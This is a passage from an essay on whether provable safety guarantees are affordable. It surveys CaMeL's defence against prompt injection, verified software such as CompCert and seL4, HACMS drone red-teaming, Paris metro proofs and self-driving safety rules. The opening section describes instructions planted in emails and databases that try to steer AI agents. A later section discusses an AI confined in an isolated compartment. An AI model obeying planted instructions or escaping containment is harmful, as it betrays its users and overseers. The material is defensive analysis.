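CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, defends against instructions planted in untrusted text without relying on the model to resist them. A language model given only the user's request writes a short program listing the steps to take. A separate model, with no access to tools, extracts information from the untrusted text. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before any tool runs. If the user asks for a summary of today's emails, the program contains no step that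 forwards files, so a planted instruction to forward them has no effect.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, some of which contain planted instructions. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this loss comparatively modest and says CaMeL is substantially more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, including marking untrusted text and giving the agent only the tools it seems to need.

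Part of the performance loss is inherent in the rule that untrusted text must not decide what the agent does next. A user may want an agent to "do whatever my landlord's email asks", but nobody can write that program before reading the email, so the system has to refuse or ask the user, however capable the model is. Other failures happen because the planning model writes a faulty program or guesses wrongly what the data will look like. These should become rarer as models get better at programming, so this part of the loss probably shrinks with scale.

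The guarantee is also narrow. It covers which actions the agent takes and where data can go, so a planted sentence can still make a summary false. This is much less than general safety, which is one reason the guarantee reduces performance so little.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies CaMeL to systems of several agents. In one of its examples, an attacker plants an instruction in a database. The text reaches the agent that queries the database and then the agent that coordinates the work, but both receive it as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as data. Security is harder when one agent writes another's instructions. The receiving agent can't do its job if it trusts none of the message, but if it trusts the whole message as though it came from the user, planted text could direct the plan. A secure design has to track which parts came from outside, and each added agent gives the designers more to track.

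### Conventional software

Verified software gives the cleanest comparison, because the guaranteed and ordinary versions can do the same job. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its developers have proved that the translation preserves the behaviour of the original code. According to CompCert's manual, the programs it produces for 64-bit ARM processors reach about 90% of the performance of those produced by GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, at GCC's first level of optimisation, which is not its fastest.

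*Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) compares an extended version of CompCert with GCC at optimization level -O2. On one ARM processor, the Cortex-A53, programs compiled with CompCert needed 10% more processor cycles on average, with individual results ranging from 23% fewer cycles to 87% more.

This cost comes from the tools, not from safety itself. Somebody has to prove each optimisation correct before CompCert can include it, so it has many fewer than GCC. In Monniaux's figures, adding verified optimisations that remove repeated calculations and unroll loops cut the cycles on the same processor by 16% on average. Without them, the programs would have needed roughly 30% more cycles than GCC's, so these additions closed about two-thirds of the gap.

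How much performance is lost also depends on what a customer would otherwise use. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) notes that makers of aircraft software often disable almost all compiler optimisations to make certification easier. For them, even CompCert's moderate level of optimisation is a gain. The same paper says this moderate level puts off developers of less critical embedded systems, who can turn on all of GCC's optimisations.

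AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen, which reported in 2018 that CompCert reduced processor load by about 28% compared with MTU's conventional compiler. The figure is based on the longest time each task could take, which engineers have to plan for in a control system. AbsInt sells CompCert and chose which customers to quote, so this shows that a large gain is possible but not that it is typical.

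Amazon's authorization engine decides whether to allow each request to the company's cloud services, about a billion every second. Engineers had good reason to leave the old engine alone, because a rewrite that changed the answer to only one request in a billion would make about one wrong decision every second.

Over four years, Amazon's engineers built a new authorization engine in the programming language Dafny and formally verified that it behaves like the old one. They deployed it in 2024. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* reports that the new engine makes decisions three times as fast as the old one, and that the team has since changed it quickly and with confidence. In a separate case, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that automated reasoning gave it the confidence to release updates every one or two months instead of three or four times a year.

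The proof doesn't account for the whole improvement. A rewrite of an old system is often faster anyway, and Amazon didn't build an unverified one for comparison. But the proof let Amazon make changes that would otherwise have been too risky. Amazon applies the same idea in s2n-bignum, a library of large-number arithmetic for cryptography. Its engineers write the routines in low-level code tuned to particular processors, which is fast but easy to get wrong, and prove them correct.

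CompCert's proof relies on a mathematical description of C and of the processor's instructions, and Amazon's engineers could use the old engine's behaviour as their specification. None of these programs needs a model of weather, patients or households, so there is little uncertainty to allow for and almost no performance is lost to a conservative model. The proofs still take labour to produce, but the finished code doesn't have to be slower. A controller for a power grid would lose more performance, because its proof must be at least as conservative as its model of the grid.

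### The measured costs compared

The figures in the table use different measures, so they can't be averaged into a single safety tax.

| Guaranteed system | Compared with | Measured difference | Main source of the cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified classifier, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Same design, trained against attacks | Standard accuracy 79.21% against 88.67%; certified 65.08% against almost none | Tools that can't verify ordinary networks | Melis and colleagues |
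| Certified classifier, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Same design, trained against attacks | Standard accuracy 53.69% against 73.55%; certified 35.84% against almost none | Tools that can't verify ordinary networks | Melis and colleagues |
| Two-billion-parameter classifier, ImageNet at radius 1 | Same size, trained for a radius about seven times smaller | Standard accuracy 41.0% against 57.0% | The stronger guarantee itself | Hu and colleagues |
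| Shielded learner in small simulated worlds | Unshielded learner | No violations, and faster learning | None visible, because the model is exact | *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* |
| CaMeL agent on AgentDojo | Undefended agent | 77% of tasks solved against 84% | A conservative rule about untrusted text, and planning errors | Debenedetti and colleagues |
| CompCert, 64-bit ARM | GCC, first optimisation level | About 90% of the performance | Immature tools | CompCert |
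| Extended CompCert, Cortex-A53 | GCC, second optimisation level | 10% more cycles on average | Immature tools | Monniaux |
| CompCert in an engine maker's software | The customer's conventional compiler | About 28% less processor load | None; a gain | AbsInt |
| Amazon's authorization engine | The unverified engine it replaced | Three times as fast | None; a gain, partly from the rewrite | *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* |

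## Which industries have paid for proof, and why?

Amazon's engineers spent four years on their verified authorization engine. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI expect other buyers to accept similar costs wherever failure is expensive enough. The railway, aviation and defence industries have had to decide for decades whether proof is worth its cost, so their record is a test of that expectation.

### Why a safety-critical buyer might pay

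A metro operator is an example of a customer with a fixed job to do and expensive accidents to avoid. It needs a controller that can run trains two minutes apart, and evidence that the controller will never drive one train into another. Without that evidence, a regulator can keep the line closed. The operator can therefore accept a safety tax that would ruin a company racing to build the most capable AI, as long as the controller still does the job.

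Such a buyer also already pays for evidence. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) point out in *The HACMS program* that certification rules greatly increase the cost of developing safety-critical software. They suggest that companies could redirect some of their certification effort to proofs, and might even spend less overall. So the buyer should compare the price of a proof with that of the reviews, documents and tests it could replace.

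Testing becomes impractical when failures have to be extremely rare. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each hour of use, independently of other hours. It survives *n* hours with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand per hour, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. Engineers usually aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours on an airliner, which would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take about 340 years.

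This argument shows that some buyers need better evidence than testing can provide, but they may not buy proofs, because a regulator may accept something cheaper, such as careful reviews and a good record with similar systems.

### An operating-system kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do any amount of damage. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code because its designers moved everything they could, including device drivers and file systems, outside it. In July 2009 a team at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government, finished proving that the kernel's C code meets its specification.

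Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. By 2014 the proofs and specifications totaled 480,000 lines. About nine of the person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The whole effort cost $362 per line of code, and the team estimated that repeating it for a new kernel would cost $127 per line.

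For comparison, Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria security standard. Even the highest level doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code. On these figures, proof cost less than conventional high-assurance development and gave a stronger guarantee, though the rule of thumb is rough and a research team's costs may differ from a company's. Proof still cost more than ordinary development. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post from the seL4 team, estimates that a similar unverified kernel cost between a third and a half as much as the verified one.

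The spending greatly improved the code. Before the main proof effort began, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered 144 more. Many were typing mistakes that could crash the kernel or let an attacker in. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. The kernel also lost little speed. Fisher and colleagues report that it passes a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified relative.

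The seL4 proof covers only one processor core and assumes that the hardware works. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that a 2026 release fixed security problems in parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, including some that Anthropic had found.

No customer or regulator had asked for the proof, so this case is weak evidence about demand. Customers came later, and *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) lists uses in national security systems, an aircraft communication system and the electric cars of the Chinese manufacturer NIO. Heiser, who helped create the kernel, thinks an effort of this size makes sense only for software that many products can reuse. He also says that most successful deployments have relied on seL4's creators or on graduates of his university, which makes the kernel harder to adopt than one would expect from its price.

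### A helicopter under attack

DARPA's programme on high-assurance military systems, HACMS, tested whether proofs would stop skilled attackers. It hired a "Red Team" of professional hackers and gave them six weeks with the documents and source code of several vehicles. They could soon take over a commercial quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

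Researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, and proved that attackers could not exploit memory errors in it. They also proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message it received. The first release gave up some function for security, keeping about 80% of the original's ability to follow a route by satellite navigation. The Red Team spent another six weeks on it and failed to break in.

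The next test included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. The researchers used seL4 to divide the computers on the helicopter and the quadcopter into two compartments each. One held the verified flight-critical code, and the other held Linux, standing in for the unverified software that most vehicles contain. This time the Red Team started with full control of the Linux compartment. They could destroy the software inside it, but they couldn't break out or disturb the flight, even when they attacked the quadcopter in mid-air. The safety pilot aboard the Little Bird noticed no difference in how it handled.

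Finally, the researchers gave both aircraft a geofence, a monitor that overrides all other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. On the helicopter, they proved that the geofence software was correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering. Hostile software loaded by a disloyal mechanic or preinstalled on a camera could not make the helicopter leave its zone.

The Red Team was not allowed to tamper with the hardware, and a failed attack can't show that no attack exists. The proofs rule out attacks that would violate the properties they describe, if their assumptions hold. The attacks gave the researchers a chance to discover a mistaken assumption, so the proofs and attacks together are better evidence than either alone.

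DARPA paid for this work as research. It hoped that military agencies would require proofs in their contracts, and that suppliers would then use the same skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps and pacemakers. Armed forces now use the seL4 kernel, but DARPA is still funding some of its proofs through another research programme. That suggests there isn't yet enough demand from ordinary buyers to fund them.

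### Driverless trains in Paris

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, is the clearest case of a buyer that insisted on proof, and it did so because testing had missed safety bugs. In the late 1980s it introduced a train-control system on the busy RER A line so that trains could run every two minutes instead of every two and a half. The software passed its validation tests but then behaved unsafely in trials on the track. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that experts found the remaining bugs by formal proof, without tools, and that there was no unsafe behaviour in the 26 years that followed.

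RATP then paid to turn the B method, a way of building software and its proof together, into an industrial tool. Engineers start from a formal specification and refine it in steps until they reach code, proving at each step that the new version meets the previous one. In 1995 RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport International, to use the method for the automatic train protection on line 14, the city's first driverless metro line. The line opened in 1998, and by 2016 its software had not needed any changes.

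The proof took surprisingly little labour. Line 14's 86,000 lines of safety-critical code generated 27,800 statements to prove. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* reports that people had to guide the proofs of 8.1% of these statements, which took 7.1 person-months, and software proved the rest. Mentre (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, confirms that none were left unproved. The proof specific to the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years for about a tenth as much code. The comparison is partly unfair because the metro figure leaves out the time engineers spent writing the models. But engineers on line 14 could also write the code in whatever form was easiest to prove, while the parts of a fast kernel depend on one another in complicated ways.

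RATP soon could no longer insist on the B method, because European procurement law required it to keep competition open and, in the early 2000s, only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, used the method. Its tenders therefore asked for the B method or anything that could demonstrate safety equally well. The European standard for railway software highly recommends formal methods for the most critical code but also accepts a process based entirely on testing, so some suppliers chose methods without proof.

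RATP responded by doing more of the proving itself. It developed a way to prove properties of a supplier's finished software, and Bonvoisin says that every use has revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed. The first use costs about as much as conventional validation, but later ones cost much less because engineers can rerun the proof after each change. He estimates that the method saves about 25% of validation work overall. These figures are RATP's assessment of its own policy, but it has kept paying for proofs after losing the power to demand them from suppliers, so it probably finds them worth the money.

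Bonvoisin considers the critical software almost mastered. He says this is far from true of the complete system of trains, track equipment, data and operating rules, and he doesn't claim that RATP can prove a whole railway safe.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators accept proof but don't require it. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives that developers must meet and requires more evidence when a failure would be more dangerous. Its supplement DO-333 explains how proofs can count toward that evidence. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) describes two purposes of testing: to demonstrate that the software meets its requirements, and to establish with high confidence that no dangerous errors remain. The company argued that formal methods can serve both purposes, sometimes better than tests.

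Much of the pressure for the supplement came from industry. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) justifies the supplement by citing the money suppliers had already invested in formal methods and their success in other industries. The group that worked on the supplement included people from Airbus, Eurocopter and Rockwell Collins, and one of its two chairs came from NASA.

Cofer and Miller, in *DO 333 case studies*, show what the evidence might look like for a flight guidance system with two channels. They used theorem proving, model checking (an exhaustive search through a design's states) and abstract interpretation, which calculates the ranges of values a program's variables could take. They meant the work as an illustration, and it falls short of a complete certification. A company using these methods to certify a real aircraft also has to show that its proof tools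 are dependable. Such tools had rarely been through that process when NASA examined it in *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. A manufacturer with an established testing department may reasonably decide that proof isn't worth the uncertainty, even if it would be cheaper in the long run.

Collision avoidance is a more interesting case for the bitter lesson. TCAS II, which airliners have carried since the 1990s, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The rules were complicated enough that researchers wrote out the system's requirements in a formal language, as *Conference Report* records of a 1994 talk. For its successor, ACAS X, people wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and set penalties for collisions and needless alerts. A computer then worked backwards from the moment when two aircraft are closest, found the advice with the lowest expected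 penalty in each situation, and stored it in a large table.

Computation replaced the hand-written rules, as Sutton would predict, but people still wrote the model and the aims. The resulting table is too big to check by reading, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins proved, under stated assumptions, which advice is safe in which situations, and compared their results with the table.

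A simplified example shows what had to be proved. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and one keeps flying level. The other pilot takes 5 seconds to react to the advice "climb" and then climbs at 25 feet per second. A near-collision occurs if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when they meet. If the advice comes 20 seconds before they meet, the pilot climbs for 15 seconds and gains 375 feet, which is enough. If it comes 8 seconds before, the pilot gains only 75 feet, which is too little. The advice is safe if it comes at least 9 seconds before they meet.

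The researchers' theorem covers all heights, speeds and timings that fit their assumptions, so it can expose an error in a situation nobody thought to simulate. In an early version of ACAS X, they found advice that conflicted with the theorem. The proof helped the developers improve the system, but the regulator approved ACAS X mainly on the basis of flight tests and large numbers of simulated encounters.

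The F-16's ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, is a trusted backup controller already in service. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When any further delay would make recovery impossible, it takes control from the pilot, performs the manoeuvre and hands control back. It can save a pilot who has lost consciousness in a tight turn. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots.

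Auto GCAS's designers put avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. If it had interrupted pilots without good reason, they would probably have switched it off and lost its protection. A verifier with a very cautious model would face the same problem. The Air Force had a strong reason to pay, since it loses its own aircraft and pilot in a crash. But it relied mainly on simulations and flight tests for evidence, so Auto GCAS shows that buyers will pay for a backup controller, not that they will pay for proof.

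### What the cases share

| System | What had to hold | Who suffers most directly from a failure | Who asked for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The code matches its specification | Owners of products that use it | Nobody; public research money paid for it |
| HACMS aircraft | They reject forged commands and stay in their zone | The armed forces | DARPA, as research |
| Paris line 14 | The train-protection software keeps to its safety rules | RATP and its passengers | RATP |
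| Airborne software under DO-178C | The software meets its requirements | Airlines, manufacturers and passengers | Nobody; the rules allow it |
| ACAS X | Two aircraft don't come too close | Airlines and passengers | Nobody made it a condition of approval |
| Auto GCAS | The aircraft doesn't hit the ground | The US Air Force and its pilots | Nobody; tests were the main evidence |

A customer made proof a condition of buying a product in only one of these six cases. The others support the weaker claim that people will pay for strong evidence of safety and will sometimes choose proof when research money or a helpful standard makes it easier.

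All six systems do a fixed job. A train controller will still be stopping trains in twenty years, so its owner can spread the cost of a proof over many years. The proved properties are also small compared with the systems. The engineers on line 14 proved the functions that keep passengers safe and left out those that only make the service run well. Nearly every system has an owner who would suffer from a failure or a regulator who could forbid its use.

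They also change slowly, which matters because a change to verified software can take much longer to prove than to write, as Klein and colleagues found with seL4. A small optimisation took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A simple new system call took a day of programming and about a week of proof. Adding interrupts and memory management took several months of programming, and the new proofs took one and a half to two person-years, about a third of the time the team had already spent on verification. Support for running critical and less critical tasks on the same computer existed for years before the seL4 Foundation announced its first proof in 2026. Customers who needed the feature before then had to use it unverified.

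### Where buyers settle for less

Medicine is rich and heavily regulated, and its failures kill people, but it relies on testing and statistics. By the earlier calculation, if none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in a thousand. That may be good enough for a drug that treats a serious disease, because leaving the disease untreated is also dangerous. Biologists couldn't prove a drug safe anyway, for the same reasons as with DNA synthesis. Most other safety-critical fields also rely on tests and past experience, which is consistent with Dickson's argument from missing examples.

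Medical device makers have less excuse for skipping proof, because their software is often small enough to verify. Fisher and colleagues mention a security researcher who showed in 2011 that he could wirelessly make his own insulin pump deliver the wrong dose. They note that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws, and think verification could become a very good investment if that changed. They also warn that proof causes delay, and where being first to market matters most, they expect full proofs to remain too expensive unless regulation, liability or insurance makes companies obtain them. A dangerous product therefore creates demand for proof only when the danger is expensive for someone who can decide to pay for the proof.

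The other obstacle is size. Heiser says verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If so, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take a hundred times the effort, or 1,100 person-years instead of seL4's 11. If engineers could split it into ten equal, independent modules, each would take 11 person-years, for a total of 110. Heiser calls this kind of calculation highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original.

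In 2017, Fisher and colleagues put the limit for the most thorough methods at around 100,000 lines of code. Engineers have used the B method on as many as 158,000 lines, proving only the critical functions. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. Ammann accepts that proof effort has scaled poorly and is counting on AI to change this.

### Which of these conditions does general AI lack?

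A general assistant has no fixed job. The same model may draft a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, so nobody can write a small property that covers everything it might do wrong. The leading laboratories also replace their models every few months, so by the time anyone finished a proof that took as long as seL4's, nobody would still be using the model it described.

The incentives are also weaker for general AI. A metro operator knows it will be held responsible for a crash on its own line, but much of the harm from a general AI disaster could fall on people who never bought the system. General AI also has no regulator comparable to the aviation authorities, under whose rules evidence for airborne software must be accepted before an aircraft can carry passengers. These cases therefore support the narrow claim well but provide very little support for the broad one.

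They give the middle claim some support, because a gatekeeper or a sealed compartment has a fixed job even when the AI behind it doesn't. HACMS came close to testing such a compartment with an AI inside. The Red Team was intelligent, hostile and free to run any code inside the Linux compartment, and the proof of the compartment's isolation didn't depend on what the team tried. An AI there would face the same barrier, provided the hardware worked as the proof assumed.

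But the Red Team had no legitimate control over the flight. An AI authorized to fly the helicopter could send it anywhere, and the compartment wouldn't stop it. Only the geofence would, and the researchers could write that because the helicopter's position is easy to measure and the permitted area is easy to describe. Within that area, the AI could still crash the helicopter into a building unless somebody also supplied a map of the buildings and a rule about how close it may fly to them.

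## What does the competition in self-driving cars show?

Isolating an AI doesn't help when its job is to steer a car. The maker can set rules for how close the car may come to other road users and check the AI's plans against those rules, or let the AI learn safe driving from data. Companies are trying both approaches in a market where the job is fixed and accidents are expensive.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

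Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published an explicit set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The rules don't guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from swerving into it, and it could avoid being surrounded only by staying off the road.

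RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors derive five rules from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take a right of way that others haven't given. A driver must also be careful where the view is limited, and avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

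These rules are the safety specification. The world model describes how cars move and how hard each one can brake and accelerate. The verifier uses that model to calculate the smallest safe gap and compares it with the actual gap. For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

- *d* is the gap in metres, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.
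- *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- *ρ* is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during that delay.
- *b_min* is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- *b_max* is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula subtracts the front car's braking distance because that car also moves forward as it stops.

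Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3, *b_min* = 4 and *b_max* = 8 m/s². Before it brakes, the rear car covers 15.4 metres and speeds up to 31.5 m/s. It then needs another 124.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the rear car must stay about 83 metres behind. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² or more instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 82.7 metres and the safe gap to about 42.

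When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. They prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. As in black-box simplex, the car always has a safe way to stop, and the proof doesn't depend on how the learned component chose its plan.

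Other researchers have checked part of this reasoning by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of the lane. It also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

The original proof of the formula is valid, but it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car might. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the formula can otherwise miss a collision, because it compares only the places where the cars stop. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the same response time and no acceleration, the formula gives a gap of about 21 metres, just enough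 for the cars to stop bumper to bumper. But the rear car would hit the front one about two seconds after starting to brake, while both were still moving. A program that applied the formula to these two cars would accept this gap as safe. The paper, which Intel funded, adds a correction for such cases.

### What the braking assumptions cost

At a given speed, a lane carries fewer cars when the gaps between them are larger. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane carries *v*/(*d* + 5) cars a second, where *v* is their speed and *d* is the gap. The table uses the same speeds, response time and acceleration as the first example and changes only the braking assumptions.

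| Rear car's minimum braking (m/s²) | Front car's maximum braking (m/s²) | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 42 m | 2,310 |
| 6 | 10 | 53 m | 1,860 |
| 4 | 8 | 83 m | 1,230 |
| 4 | 10 | 94 m | 1,090 |
| 4 | No limit | 139 m | 750 |

Koopman and colleagues mention that some driver-assistance systems keep two seconds behind the car in front. At 30 m/s that is a gap of 60 metres, which lets a lane carry about 1,660 cars an hour. RSS permits more traffic than this if the rear car can rely on braking at 6 m/s² and the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the rear car can rely on only 4 m/s², RSS permits about a quarter less traffic than the two-second rule. Slowing to 20 m/s recovers some of that loss, because the required gap falls to 43 metres and the lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour, but journeys take 50% longer.

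In *Vision Zero* (2019), the three inventors of RSS argued that their method could eliminate accidents without reducing the flow of traffic. On these figures, that is possible only with good brakes and fairly optimistic assumptions about the car in front.

A sound overapproximation would set the front car's maximum braking above anything a car can do. The inventors chose not to require this, because without a limit a driver would have to treat every car ahead as if it were stationary. They want regulators to set reasonable values instead. If the front car has unusually good tyres, or hits a boulder, it may stop faster than the agreed limit, and the rear car may hit it even though the verifier made no mistake. The guarantee therefore depends partly on an agreement about what drivers may assume of one another. Mobileye gives the example of a street lined with parked cars. If a car prepared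 for a child on a fast electric bike to appear from behind any of them, it would have to drive so slowly that it would block the road.

Weather makes the choice of assumptions much harder. For two cars doing 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps ranging from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent grip and the front car very little, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car isn't. Nobody would tolerate the longest gap on a dry day. The researchers propose dividing driving conditions into small sets, proving a safe gap for each, and having the car estimate which set it is in. On a good road the gap might be 40 metres. If the car then met ice that limited its braking to between 0.1 and 0.3 g, it would need 338 metres. Each proof would still be valid, but the car would have to estimate which one applied.

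RSS also assumes that the car knows where everything is. Mobileye therefore aims for zero failures in its driving decisions but measures its perception system by how often it fails. It uses two subsystems, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and multiplies their failure rates. If each missed a critical object once in about 30,000 hours, and the misses were independent, both would miss it about once in a billion hours. A snowstorm that affected both would make the true rate much higher.

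### How the companies divide the work

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has moved a long way towards Sutton's position. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replacing many small modules with a few large models, so that data determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". But Waymo refuses to let one network turn images directly into steering. A separate onboard layer checks every path the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision.

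Such a check needs information with a plain meaning, but the parts of a neural network usually pass each other long lists of numbers that have none. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's model uses these lists but also produces a compact description of objects, their properties and the layout of the road. Sutton advised against building in such concepts, but Waymo keeps them partly because they allow it to check the driver's plans.

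This layer provides much weaker assurance than a small proof checker. Waymo calls it AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so people have to trust it on test results. The model that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating that path, so one mistake about the scene could affect both the path and its validation. Some dangers are also hard to write as rules. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, a check on distances would let the car drive past. Waymo relies on a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to recognise the danger and suggest another route.

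Mobileye also trains most of its system. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate learned models for parts of the driving task, together with RSS, which supplies safety principles "that don't need to be learned". According to TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, chief executive Amnon Shashua has said that Mobileye trains driving decisions in simulation and can run a billion simulated hours overnight.

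In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) respond to the bitter lesson by name. They agree that scale helps but think it works too slowly for rare dangers. In the usual scaling laws, a network's error falls as a small power of the amount of data and the number of parameters. If that power is 0.1, cutting the error by a factor of 10,000 takes 10⁴⁰ times as much data and as many parameters. They add that training minimises the average error. Fallen motorcyclists almost never appear in the data, so training does little to correct a network that always fails to recognise them.

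Their remedy is Meteor, an AI agent that studies a network's failures and describes a likely cause in words, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then finds or generates more examples, tests whether the failure recurs, and passes the examples on for training. This agrees with Sutton more than it contradicts him, because search and learned models take over work that human engineers used to do. The figure of 10⁴⁰ is a good argument against collecting more of the same data, but Waymo doesn't rely on that either. Its automated critic picks out bad driving from millions of miles a week for retraining. So RSS is the part of Mobileye's design that departs from the bitter lesson.

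Tesla appears to have gone furthest towards unrestricted learning. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, who compete with Tesla, describe its Full Self-Driving software as a single network that turns camera images into driving decisions without hand-written code in between. A network trained this way could still have a separate check on its output. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the largest models still hallucinate. He is right about the models, but Waymo also competes with Tesla.

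The chip maker Nvidia offers an open driving model that carmakers can adapt to their own data. TechTime's *NVIDIA’s Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye* considers this a long-term threat to Mobileye, since a carmaker with an open planner has less reason to license Mobileye's. The model threatens RSS less, because a carmaker can put the same distance check behind any planner. General Motors' *Compound AI* (2026) argues for a structured middle path between separate modules and pure end-to-end learning.

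### The crash record

Waymo's published crash data cover the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with a serious or fatal injury over the same distance. That works out to about 58 crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo, a reduction of 95%. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, about 180 instead of 1,020.

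The reductions differ by type of crash:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

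The smallest reduction is in the kind of crash that the RSS distance formula addresses. The data include crashes regardless of fault, and a careful car can still be hit from behind, so the result probably doesn't mean that Waymo's cars follow too closely. If other drivers caused most of these 88 crashes, they illustrate why RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause an accident.

The overall result looks solid, though Waymo did the analysis itself. The crash reports go to the federal road-safety regulator, and Waymo publishes lists that let other researchers repeat the comparison. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review but that the cars drive only on pre-mapped city roads. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the figures don't apply to driving there.

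Mobileye has no comparable driverless record. Mobileye (2026) reports that its system is in more than 60% of the vehicles with valid German permits for testing Level 4 driving, in which a car needs no human driver within set conditions. That suggests commercial interest, but a testing permit isn't evidence of safety. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Mobileye plans to have about 100 driverless taxis in an American city in 2027 and about 17,000 within five years.

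### What the design can explain

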